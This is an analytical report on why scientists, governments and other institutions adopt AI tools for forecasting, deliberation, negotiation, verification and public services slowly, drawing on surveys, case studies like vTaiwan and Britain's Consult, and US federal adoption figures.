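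About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments. If a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and AI raises the number it thinks of from 10 to 15, its backlog grows by 5 a month. It learns more only if it gets better at choosing which 10 to test. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study hadn't examined the quality of the waiting hypotheses, so the backlog could contain discoveries or mediocre ideas. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which is a reason to suspect that some of the waiting ideas are mediocre.

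Scientists also use AI more for some tasks than others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic found that scientists use Claude most for work it already does well, rather than for the problems they consider hardest.

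A scientist can usually decide alone to ask a chatbot about a paper, but an institution has to act to provide more laboratory space or speed up a clinical trial, and the backlog forms at those steps.

### Better judgment is hard to see, and others get much of the benefit

Yagudin and colleagues suggest that a forecasting system could make a company's decisions 20% better without anyone noticing. For example, suppose 60% of an organization's decisions turn out well and a tool raises this to 72%, which is a fifth better. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the organization would have to compare about 240 decisions made with the tool and 240 made without it. A ministry that makes a dozen comparable decisions a year would take 40 years to make that many.

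The calculation shows that the problem is real, but not that it led institutions to reject the tools. The best evidence on motives comes from the intelligence interviews, where one analyst said of the prediction market, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." The analyst apparently hadn't heard about the market's record. That is a slightly different problem and an easier one, because a forecasting tool can build a track record on hundreds of small questions long before anyone can tell whether it improved the big decisions. Another interviewee thought that a few stories of forecasts changing a senior official's mind would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

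Even a visible improvement may not earn much for whoever made it possible. If a forecast helps a hospital prepare for an epidemic, patients and neighboring hospitals also benefit, but the company selling the forecast can charge only for the part of the gain that its customer notices. When Kalshi opened markets on COVID-19 cases in 2021, they attracted about $8,000 each in trading, and Schwarz saw no sign of a hospital system or government body using them. The difficulty of charging for shared benefits could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that, with so little trading, the markets' forecasts were far off several times, and a sensible hospital might have ignored them anyway.

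A comparison with commercial forecasting is somewhat better evidence for this barrier. Companies that predict a single thing their customers care about, such as sales, have done well. Yagudin and colleagues mention one valued at $1.1 billion. The buyer of a sales forecast gets most of the benefit and can check the forecast at the end of the quarter. Because both are true of sales forecasts, the comparison can't show which matters more. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for instance by subsidizing forecasts for some public bodies and not others.

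### Checking takes time

The time spent checking AI output is the best-measured barrier to adoption. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, to ask for clarification, checks or revisions, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may also have checked answers outside the chat, so they didn't necessarily accept the rest unchecked.

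The effort needed to check a result varies by field. Mathematicians can test a proof against formal rules, while biologists may have to make a protein and try it in a living system. With a forecast, people can check only the reasoning before they have to decide. Alexander's $8 forecast came with 212 sources, which would take almost 18 hours to read at five minutes each.

But the same scientists use AI constantly, so checking hasn't stopped them from adopting it. It seems to limit how deeply they use AI more than how widely. Checking may be a bigger burden in an institution, because the person who signs the report has to be able to defend it and may not be the person who saved time by using AI. The surveys of scientists didn't test this last point, so it is only an argument.

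### Embarrassment and hidden bias

Numerical forecasts are easier to prove inaccurate than vague ones. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought middle-ranking officials might have been apprehensive about the prediction market "because it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate." Another pointed out that the market gave everyone's opinion equal weight regardless of rank. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yagudin and colleagues quote, makes a similar argument about companies. Managers on a hiring committee may want to choose a candidate who will be their ally, and a public estimate of who would do the job best makes that harder.

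This explanation is easy to accept too quickly. The interviewee was speculating about colleagues, and the 60% who mentioned bureaucratic politics include people who meant only that no office was responsible for the market. Also, 60% of the interviewees said they would support a rule requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, which would be surprising if they all feared exposure. Those who opposed the rule worried that analysts would comply only as a formality. But people who agree to talk about forecasting projects are probably less afraid of them than most.

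An official can ask a chatbot for a probability without leaving a record that a superior will see. If embarrassment is the main obstacle, such private use should spread through an agency while published forecasts stay rare. If officials don't ask privately either, they probably don't find the answers useful. An agency could measure private use with an anonymous survey.

Hidden bias is the barrier with the least evidence. In a speculative exchange in the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader suggested that much depends on whether people trust the models not to be subtly biased. Forethought agreed that trust matters and said some applications may have to wait for it. It added that tests of "epistemic virtue," which compare models for bias, flattery and manipulation, would help. The reader agreed that the tests were important, but worried more that half of the intended users would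 think a tool leaned left and the other half that it leaned right, even if it were perfectly fair. The reader proposed a new model with fully public training data.

Community Notes provides some evidence that people with opposing views will accept an AI's correction, at least on posts where agreement is possible. A note is approved only when raters who usually disagree agree on it. Raters can see when AI wrote a note, and they still approve AI notes more often than the average human note. However, they can also read the whole note and open its source. An AI's estimate of the probability of war gives readers much less to inspect, and a reader who suspects the model of bias has no easy way to check.

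### Is slow adoption sometimes right?

Institutions may be slow to adopt these tools because the tools aren't good enough or because people would trust them too much, and there is decent evidence for parts of this. Most AI forecasters are still well behind professionals. The top ten aren't, but a government department may not know how to tell them from the rest. Yagudin and colleagues, who had no stake in defending bureaucracies, concluded that most companies shouldn't run an internal prediction market because of the work of writing questions, the demands on employees' time and the damage to morale.

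Adopting AI quickly can also have drawbacks, as its use in science shows. Only 27% of researchers in the survey cited by Issues in Science and Technology thought they had adequate training in AI tools, and just 22% of those in the United States expected AI to improve the quality of their work. Far more than 22% use it, which suggests that some feel pressure to produce more, faster. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow the range of topics studied. If AI draws scientists toward the same topics, science as a whole could be worse off even though each scientist made a reasonable choice for their own career.

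On the other hand, Anthropic's data suggest that users can be selective, since scientists rely on Claude most where it performs well. An institution could be selective too, but it would have to try the tool on its own questions, score the results and reject it if it did badly. The published comparison favored the intelligence market, though not conclusively, and the market closed because no office would take it over, not because it failed such a test. We can therefore infer little from its closure about whether its forecasts deserved to be used.

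Overreliance is also more of a worry for individuals than for institutions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or believe a rumor usually has nobody to review the answer. An agency can require a second opinion, record the forecast and compare it with the outcome. If officials already consult chatbots privately, keeping AI out of the formal process doesn't prevent overreliance, and it means nobody tracks how accurate the answers are.

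## How far have AI tools for negotiation, deliberation and verification been adopted, and what holds them back?

Coordination tools are often harder to adopt than forecasting tools because one party can't use them alone. A ministry can start using a forecasting tool on its own, but an AI mediator is useless to one side of a dispute if the other side won't talk to it, and an AI inspector can't check compliance with a treaty if one of the signatories won't show it anything.

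### When every party has to accept

If five parties must all accept a tool, and each independently accepts with probability 0.5, the chance that all five accept is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Even if each accepts with probability 0.9, the chance is only 59%. A 90% acceptance rate would be excellent for a company selling to five separate customers, but a mediator who needs all five parties to accept could not start in about two disputes out of five.

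In practice, the parties' decisions are rarely independent. Suppose their doubts are mostly about whoever runs the tool, and there is an even chance that they all trust this host. If they do, each accepts with probability 0.9, and if not, with probability 0.1. Each party still accepts half the time on average, but all five now accept about 30% of the time. A respected first mover can have a similar effect, and a rule that obliges some parties to take part leaves fewer to persuade.

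| What links the parties' decisions | Calculation | Chance that all five accept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each accepts with probability 0.5 | 0.5⁵ | 3% |
| Nothing, and each accepts with probability 0.6 | 0.6⁵ | 8% |
| Nothing, and each accepts with probability 0.9 | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| A host whom they all trust or all distrust | 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ | 30% |
| A first mover who accepts with probability 0.5 and raises the others to 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9⁴ | 33% |
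| A rule that obliges four of the five | 0.5 | 50% |

These probabilities are illustrative, but they suggest that finding the right host can matter more than making the tool slightly more attractive to each party. Relying on one host also raises the chance that nobody accepts, from 3% to 30% in the example.

Some tools can work without everyone taking part. A city, for example, can consult its residents online even if most of them ignore the consultation. But the consultation won't change anything unless the officials who can act on the result accept it, and they are usually the hardest to persuade.

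### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis, which dates from 2012, is open-source software for consulting large numbers of people. The organizer writes short statements about an issue. Participants agree, disagree or pass on each one, and can add their own statements, but they can't reply to each other. The software uses machine learning to group people who vote alike, and shows where the groups agree and differ.

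The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, which grew out of the Sunflower Movement, a wave of mass protests in Taiwan in 2014. The government asked a community of volunteer programmers to design a way to listen to the public nationwide. The first test, in August 2015, was on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber, according to *vTaiwan*, an account by the organization behind Polis, the Computational Democracy Project. The process combined Polis with other software and face-to-face meetings, and focused on online issues where ordinary lawmaking had stalled. Staff from the agencies responsible for an issue had to take part.

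Noveck writes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that more than 200,000 people helped to draft 26 pieces of national legislation through vTaiwan. She also quotes one of its creators, the former legislator Jason Hsu, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. The government didn't have to adopt its recommendations, so "legislators don't take it seriously," Hsu said. The Computational Democracy Project lists vTaiwan as ongoing, which doesn't contradict Hsu, since a consultation can continue after it has lost its influence. Volunteers now run it entirely, according to the Doughnut Economics Action Lab's *Taiwan’s digital and participatory democracy*.

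Taiwan's rule solved only part of the all-parties problem, because it obliged officials to attend but not to act. Hsu blames the lack of an obligation to act, but that can't by itself explain why vTaiwan mattered in 2015 and stopped mattering later if the government was equally free to ignore it in 2015. Perhaps the early consultations depended on particular ministers who wanted them, as corporate prediction markets depended on a few enthusiasts. Participation doesn't guarantee influence on policy elsewhere either. Noveck reports that Madrid's online platform attracted almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals from residents, of which one became policy.

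Polis has outlasted vTaiwan's influence. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, traced 293 Polis consultations, including some by governments in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. That is about 20 a year worldwide, although the true number must be higher because organizers can run the software on their own servers. The largest in his data was run by Aufstehen, a German left-wing political movement, which asked its early supporters in 2018 what it should stand for. In total, 33,547 people took part.

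Gelauff analyzed 119 consultations with at least 100 voters each and found that the results depend partly on choices participants never see. The software always reports between two and five groups, regardless of how opinion divides. The organizer picks the opening statements and decides which new ones to allow. Nobody can reproduce the published groups from the votes alone, because the software starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. Gelauff recommends that organizers analyze the complete data again after voting closes. This would also help build trust, because a losing side is more likely to accept a result it can check.

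### The Habermas Machine

Polis finds statements that people already agree on, while the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, tries to write new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants, mostly in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

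Each participant spent five minutes privately writing an opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system used these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used those criticisms to produce a revised set of statements for a final vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

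The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator, with training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater length. But the mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced diplomat.

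Tessler and colleagues also found that groups agreed more after AI mediation. They measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. In one set of experiments, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Most of this movement came from a minority of participants, since people reported no change in their view in 60% of rounds. Views converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having someone, human or AI, collect opinions privately and propose a compromise.

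Minority opinions also shaped the statements. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism.

The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the British population for a virtual citizens' assembly, which met for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and its statements weren't binding. The experiment is good evidence that AI can draft statements of common ground but only weak evidence that it can settle disputes, because endorsing a paragraph about asylum policy is much easier than accepting a settlement that requires you to give something up.

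*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's criticism that the system's aim of optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas himself understood it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement without hiding it. That answers part of the criticism, but the system still selects statements by predicted approval, so a vague statement could beat one that raises an awkward trade-off.

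The team's later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), is mostly about what would have to improve before public use. They warn that statements for very large groups might be short and bland, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody held. The model may also predict preferences less accurately for people unlike those in its training data. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in groups of ten and repeating. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. They say this still needs testing in real-world settings.

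### Public consultations since 2024

The largest recent American example is in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green. In early 2025 the county asked residents what they wanted for the area's future. Nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of Bowling Green's population, cast more than a million votes on each other's ideas in 33 days, according to Woodruff and Carlson's *How a Kentucky community is using AI*. Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, used AI to sort and summarize the results. Over half of the proposals had 80% agreement.

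The county government was a natural host, and residents could vote on a lunch break instead of attending a meeting. The high level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because people can support more parks, more affordable housing and less building on farmland in separate votes, and the county still has to choose between them. Officials were left to decide which ideas to carry out. A national version, We the People, followed with about 2,500 participants from every congressional district, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*.

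Finland looks closer to lasting use. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* reports that Sitra, a Finnish innovation organization, began running local Polis consultations with county welfare services in 2023. More than 12,000 people took part in the local consultations, and over 18,000 took part in a national one in 2024. Gelauff lists a new version of the Finnish software from 2026, so it is still being maintained.

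Such continuity is unusual. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* examined 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries and found that most adoption was ad hoc or through pilots. The most common uses were analyzing what people had written, answering participants' questions and translating. A government can adopt these on its own, without asking participants to accept an AI as a go-between.

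Consult, a tool from the British government's AI incubator, picks out the themes in responses to public consultations. Britain runs about 600 consultations a year, and one that receives 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts about three months. In a 2025 test on Scottish responses about cosmetic procedures, Consult helped analysts work faster but had trouble identifying themes it had missed. The government estimates that using it for every consultation would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. That is £267 an hour, so the £20 million must either include more than analysts' wages or be too high.

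Organizers have also used AI repeatedly to run meetings. Stanford University's online platform manages the queue of speakers and encourages quiet people to join in. The Chilean Senate used it in 2021 for a three-day discussion among 514 citizens about pensions and healthcare. Researchers have since used it for two-day discussions in six countries, as *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes. People may accept an AI that keeps order more readily than one that writes their conclusions, because they can all see whether it gave them a turn.

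Faster analysis doesn't give officials a reason to act on what they learn. The OECD concludes that AI can't repair a weak connection between consultations and decisions. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) draws on nearly two decades of designing public meetings for local governments. In Gordon's experience, officials gain politically from holding a meeting but very little from analyzing what people said, and they fear that listening will make them accountable for more than they can deliver. If he is right, some officials could prefer leaving comments unread to using a tool that makes public demands clearer.

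Participants' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026), which explores delegating deliberation to AI representatives, points out that existing tools speed up the mediator but leave people with as much to read and write as before. In Bowling Green, the average participant voted about 125 times. An AI representative could do this work for them, but everyone would have to trust a representative as well as a host.

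### Negotiation

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes giving each side an AI delegate to deal with the neutral, confidential mediator described earlier. Each side tells its delegate what it wants, and the delegate returns from the mediator with a proposal and an explanation of what it would take to get more.

Even with a perfectly secure mediator, bargainers can gain by lying about what they would accept. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100. If both tell the truth, a mediator that splits the difference sets the price at $80. If the seller instead claims to need at least $90, the price rises to $95. But if the buyer also lies and offers no more than $70, the mediator finds no deal, although any price between $60 and $100 would have suited both. Forethought notes that mathematical results rule out a complete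 solution unless the mediator gives up many good deals. Otherwise, designers can only make lying less rewarding or harder to do well.

Some of the evidence that AI can negotiate well comes from games. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances by chat. But Cicero had an obvious goal, which was to win the game for itself. A neutral mediator has to serve both sides, and an AI negotiating on someone's behalf has to understand what they want.

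Businesses already use simpler systems. Since 2021, Walmart has used a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate terms with some of its smaller suppliers. Once both sides accept the terms, they are bound by an ordinary contract. Walmart could introduce the chatbot because suppliers want its business and so have a reason to cooperate with whatever system it chooses. Two rival governments don't have that kind of relationship, and neither would let the other choose the negotiator.

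Forethought also expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business. It thinks the security needed for high-stakes negotiations is not yet possible, and suggests starting with low-stakes questions, such as what temperature to keep an office. Among the OECD's examples, the closest AI has come to a peace process is in Libya, where the United Nations ran five live polls on the AI platform Remesh in 2020 and 2021 to learn what Libyans thought about the civil war and their country's future. The polls didn't involve bargaining between the warring parties.

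AI arbitration may be easier to introduce. Companies would agree in a contract to send any dispute to an AI adjudicator, with a right of appeal to people. Both might accept this more readily before a dispute arises, when neither knows whom the adjudicator would favor. Courts would still have to enforce the decisions. Forethought suggests running an AI adjudicator alongside ordinary arbitration, with only the human decision counting. This would show how often the two agree without anyone risking money on the AI's decision.

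### Verification

Parties sometimes reject a mutually beneficial agreement because they can't check whether the others are complying. Inspections can solve this, but they may also reveal unrelated secrets. AI could help because a company or government could let an AI inspector read everything and then delete both the AI and the data, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had read.

In Forethought's design, two organizations jointly hire an AI auditor and give it a list of questions. The auditor examines one organization's records, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both. In the report, it answers the questions and says how confident it is that it saw enough and that nobody tried to mislead it. Only the report leaves the secure system. Both organizations have to trust the model and the computer it runs on, and the one being inspected might fabricate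 convincing records. Forethought considers the design technologically difficult, and lists legal audits, financial audits and supply chains as possible early applications.

The auditor would also have to be extremely reliable. If it checked 100 sites every month and wrongly reported a violation in 1% of checks, it would make about 12 false accusations a year. Friendly companies might settle each one with a phone call, but that many false alarms between hostile governments could destroy their agreement.

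AI verification tools are easier to introduce where one party already has a legal right to see the information. Forethought suggests working with an American inspector general, an official who investigates a government agency from within, to check whether the agency is justified in withholding documents from the public. The inspector general can already read the documents, so the agency doesn't have to consent.

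The history of arms control also suggests that countries start monitoring each other sooner when they don't need permission. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, and in 1972 the two countries agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites when they were verifying arms agreements. Inspections on the ground took longer. The two governments were arguing about them in nuclear test ban talks by the late 1950s, but neither gave the other's inspectors wide access to missile sites until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

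Doubts about measurement could delay a treaty even after it was signed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each country used its own equipment to measure an explosion at the other's test site, and they ratified the treaty in 1990.

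We can't infer from these delays how long an AI inspector would take to win trust. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved greatly in the late 1980s, and better instruments might have achieved little without that. These are also cases in which the parties eventually agreed. The joint measurements of 1988 are still a useful model, because each side could compare the other's method with its own before relying on it. Rival governments could test an AI auditor in the same way, on records whose contents both already know.

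### Who else would use these tools?

AI tools for negotiation and verification could also help people planning a crime find partners, divide the gains and make sure nobody cheats. Forethought's warning about small cliques seizing power also covers companies that fix prices and AI developers that collude against the public. Confidential tools are the most worrying, because the privacy that lets two governments share secrets safely would also protect conspirators.

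Small groups may benefit from these tools first. If each party accepts a tool with probability 0.9, independently of the others, there is a 59% chance that all five members of a cartel accept it, but only about a 0.5% chance that all fifty organizations trying to coordinate against the cartel do. This exaggerates the difference, because a large coalition doesn't always need everyone, but the cartel still has fewer parties to persuade.

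Forethought replies that people should speed up only carefully chosen designs. It expects better coordination to bring very large benefits, and perhaps to be close to necessary for a safe transition to advanced AI. It also expects someone to build these tools anyway, with less thought for the risks. This second argument is a better reason to influence how the tools work than to hurry them, because releasing price-fixing software two years earlier would add two years of price-fixing even if someone would have built it eventually.

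Forethought thinks open, transparent facilitation is unlikely to be misused, which seems right, since people planning a crime are unlikely to discuss it in public. For tools that match people with similar aims, Forethought sees a conflict between protecting users' privacy and preventing criminal collusion, and says it doesn't know how to resolve it.

Forethought is much less specific about confidential monitoring, where the stakes are highest. Two AI companies could use the same auditor to check that both were keeping a promise to slow down or to keep prices high. Forethought advises projects to be thoughtful and sensitive to possible harms, but a funder can't use that advice to tell a safe design from a dangerous one. A more useful rule might require the parties to publish the questions they put to the auditor while keeping the underlying data secret. A regulator could then see that two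 companies were monitoring each other's prices. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which designs are best and hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else.

The effect of "charter tech", one of its safer examples, also depends on how widely the tool spreads. It would check an institution's rules, such as a constitution or a company's bylaws, for loopholes that someone could abuse. Forethought thinks it could be very beneficial if access is broad, because people could close the loopholes it finds. But if a few well-funded groups adopt it years before the institutions they want to control, they could use the loopholes first.

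## Why do governments adopt AI late, and what does the delay risk?

Governments lag mainly in building AI into services and decisions, and less in giving it to their staff. In one week of 2026, more than two million people at the US Defense Department used AI chatbots. Most large civilian agencies have chatbots too, but most of the more specialized AI projects they report are still trials or plans.

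### How far have governments got?

US civilian agencies publish an annual list of their uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the list for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Some of the growth is only better record-keeping. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 uses to 425 because it started including research projects. Without NASA, the overall increase is about 50%. Some agencies also listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally more than once.

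Five large agencies account for over half of the reported AI uses. On average, large agencies reported 211 uses each and small agencies reported 5. Among projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were in a pilot or hadn't reached one, roughly a third were in operation, and agencies had retired about 9%.

These lists leave out the Defense Department, where chatbots have spread very quickly. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with 80,000 users and had 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Constantin calls these daily users, but Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes them only as workers who use the platform. More than two million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), about two-thirds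 of the three million military and civilian staff with access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Only about a quarter of the weekly users are heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

The best figure for civilian agencies is for access to chatbots. According to FedScoop, a senior budget official told a conference that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot.

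Figures for other countries are older. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a European Commission database of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses of AI in the European Union, 58% of which were still in planning, development or a pilot. In a Latin American database, 70% were in operation, but its compilers relied on public information, which seldom covers unfinished projects. The OECD also quotes a British government review in which only 8% of AI projects showed measurable benefits. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, concludes that the British government has no clear plan for putting its digital ambitions into practice.

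Specialist staff are scarce almost everywhere. Seventy percent of British government bodies named a lack of skills as a barrier to AI in 2024. In the United States, about 8% of federal technical job listings mentioned AI that year, or 318 posts. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its study in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the specialists hired in 2024 were still on probation when the government began to cut its workforce, which made them easy to dismiss.

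### One British tool, from first test to rollout

Consult is a British tool for sorting responses to public consultations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built it in-house, so it did not have to choose an outside supplier.

| Date | Stage | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Comparison with human reviewers complete | |
| May 2025 | Results of first live use, on about 2,000 responses in Scotland | 6 months |
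| October 2025 | Results from a review of the water industry, with over 50,000 responses | 5 months |
| September 2026 | A few live tests, with no new consultations accepted | 11 months |
| 2027 | Planned wider rollout | At least 4 months |

The whole process will therefore take at least 26 months from the first evaluation. In May 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, expected to use Consult in his own department "very soon," with others in Whitehall to follow, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*. Sixteen months later, DSIT was offering civil servants a place on a waiting list for the tool, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

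Consult did reasonably well from the start. In the first comparison, two policy advisers and the tool each sorted 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the correct answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. But it took three minutes instead of six hours, and the advisers skipped or misplaced some responses.

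By the time of the water review, Consult did at least as well as people. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that it sorted the responses in about two hours for £240. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, but Consult had two chances to find a match. The F1 score is a fairer measure. It combines the share of assigned themes that were right with the share of right themes that were found, and a perfect score is 1. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

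According to the same announcement, Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. That works out to a plausible £267 a day, so the government's other figure of 75,000 hours was probably a mistake.

DSIT gives no reason for the wait until 2027, but its May 2025 record of the tool lists several unsolved problems. Each department had to complete its own data-protection assessment and sign an agreement. DSIT's team was still loading the data by hand, and nobody had settled who would run Consult in routine use. DSIT also mentions legal concerns about how to use AI while making sure officials properly read and consider every response.

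The legal concern is serious because English courts expect officials to consider conscientiously what people tell them before deciding. It isn't obvious that checking a sample is enough, however accurate the model is. Experts spent 22 hours checking the water results. In the Scottish test, reviewing one response took a median of 23 seconds, and at that pace 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours. So the experts probably checked only a small part of the sorting closely, although the team also reviewed stakeholders' responses by hand.

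Assist, a chatbot for government press and publicity staff, spread faster. Its pilot began in November 2023, and by May 2025 more than 200 public bodies had it, according to Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025). The guide gives a "70% adoption rate," but also reports that just over half of government communicators had ever used the tool and that 30% of users logged in weekly. Drafting a press release raises fewer legal questions than summarizing what citizens told a minister, and the author reads the whole draft anyway.

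A tool can also become obsolete during the delay. Another in-house assistant, Redbox, had 5,330 users at its peak, but the government stopped developing it once Microsoft and others offered similar products as part of existing software deals. Its engineers applied what they had learned to other government tools.

### Why it takes so long

Government budgets and approvals suit technology that changes slowly. US agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they have to guess what AI will cost and be able to do by then. A system needs a security assessment before an agency can run it, and a major change usually triggers another. Repeated assessments are a heavy burden when suppliers replace their models every few months. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's platform at the end of August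 2026 after months of security testing. Google's Gemini had been there since December.

Old computer systems and scattered data hinder some tools more than others. A chatbot needs little from an agency's files, and its license is cheap. The OECD estimates that licenses for a trial like Australia's, with 7,600 staff over six months, would cost about $1.37 million. The Australian Treasury calculated that a license would pay for itself if it saved a mid-level official 13 minutes a week. But a system that checks tax returns or benefit claims needs records that may be on paper, in incompatible formats, or at another agency that takes months to approve sharing them. Tax authorities told the OECD that pilots are cheap and easy, but that costs can rise steeply when pilots expand.

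Agencies without technical staff depend on contractors to build systems and have trouble judging the result. In the American inventory, contractors had a part in 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave this information. Contractors can cost three or four times as much per person as government employees, according to a British review cited by the OECD.

Officials also have little personal incentive to try new tools. Suppose a tool has a 90% chance of saving £1 million and a 10% chance of causing a £2 million failure. The public gains £700,000 on average, but an official who gets no credit for the saving and all the blame for the failure has good reason not to use it. Gilbert (2026) writes in *How AI can transform policymaking*, from experience in the British government, that policymakers anxious about measurable outcomes sometimes choose policies whose effects nobody can detect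 until those responsible have moved on.

Yet the same government can be reckless. Gilbert's main example, which didn't involve AI, is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in 2014. The Ministry of Justice introduced it quickly and without a pilot, over the objections of probation staff. It paid private companies partly by whether offenders committed new crimes, but reoffending figures take two years to arrive, so there was no early warning of failure. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Fear of blame didn't prevent this, so it can't be the whole explanation for slowness. Officials also get little credit for testing and running a reform carefully, while a minister gets credit for announcing it.

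Surveys usually rank lack of skills as the main barrier, but people find it easier to tell an interviewer that they need training than that they fear for their careers. The Pentagon is a better test because it has strict security rules and many old systems, yet it went from 80,000 chatbot users to two million a week in nine months as its leaders urged people to use the tools. Civilian technologists who had expanded a pilot told Brookings that it mattered to have a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment, and that White House directives gave them cover. Pressure from the top therefore probably explains much of the difference in how fast chatbots spread. It may do less to speed up tools like Consult, whose minister was enthusiastic from the beginning.

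### The argument that delay is dangerous

In the Forethought essay *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI and would probably fall further behind. Companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use it better, and competition forces them to keep up, but government agencies have no such pressure. Since AI is improving quickly, even a constant delay would leave agencies with increasingly inferior tools.

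One danger is weaker oversight. If companies use advanced AI to develop products, lobby and manage their legal affairs while regulators work as before, the regulators may not notice important decisions until it is too late to affect them. An agency without its own experts also has to rely on suppliers to tell it what their systems do. Power could also shift within government toward the bodies that use AI most. As a small example, Pentagon officials have boasted that they use AI to write reports to Congress. These reports help Congress supervise the military, and if AI makes them quicker to write but members of Congress still read them without AI, the Pentagon gains an advantage without anyone intending it.

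The other danger is that a slow-moving government will rush to adopt AI everywhere after a crisis or a conspicuous failure. It would then have to choose systems quickly, with inexperienced staff, little time for testing and perhaps only a few suppliers. Those systems would also be more capable than today's, so mistakes could do more harm. Vaintrob concludes that it is safer to adopt AI gradually now than suddenly later.

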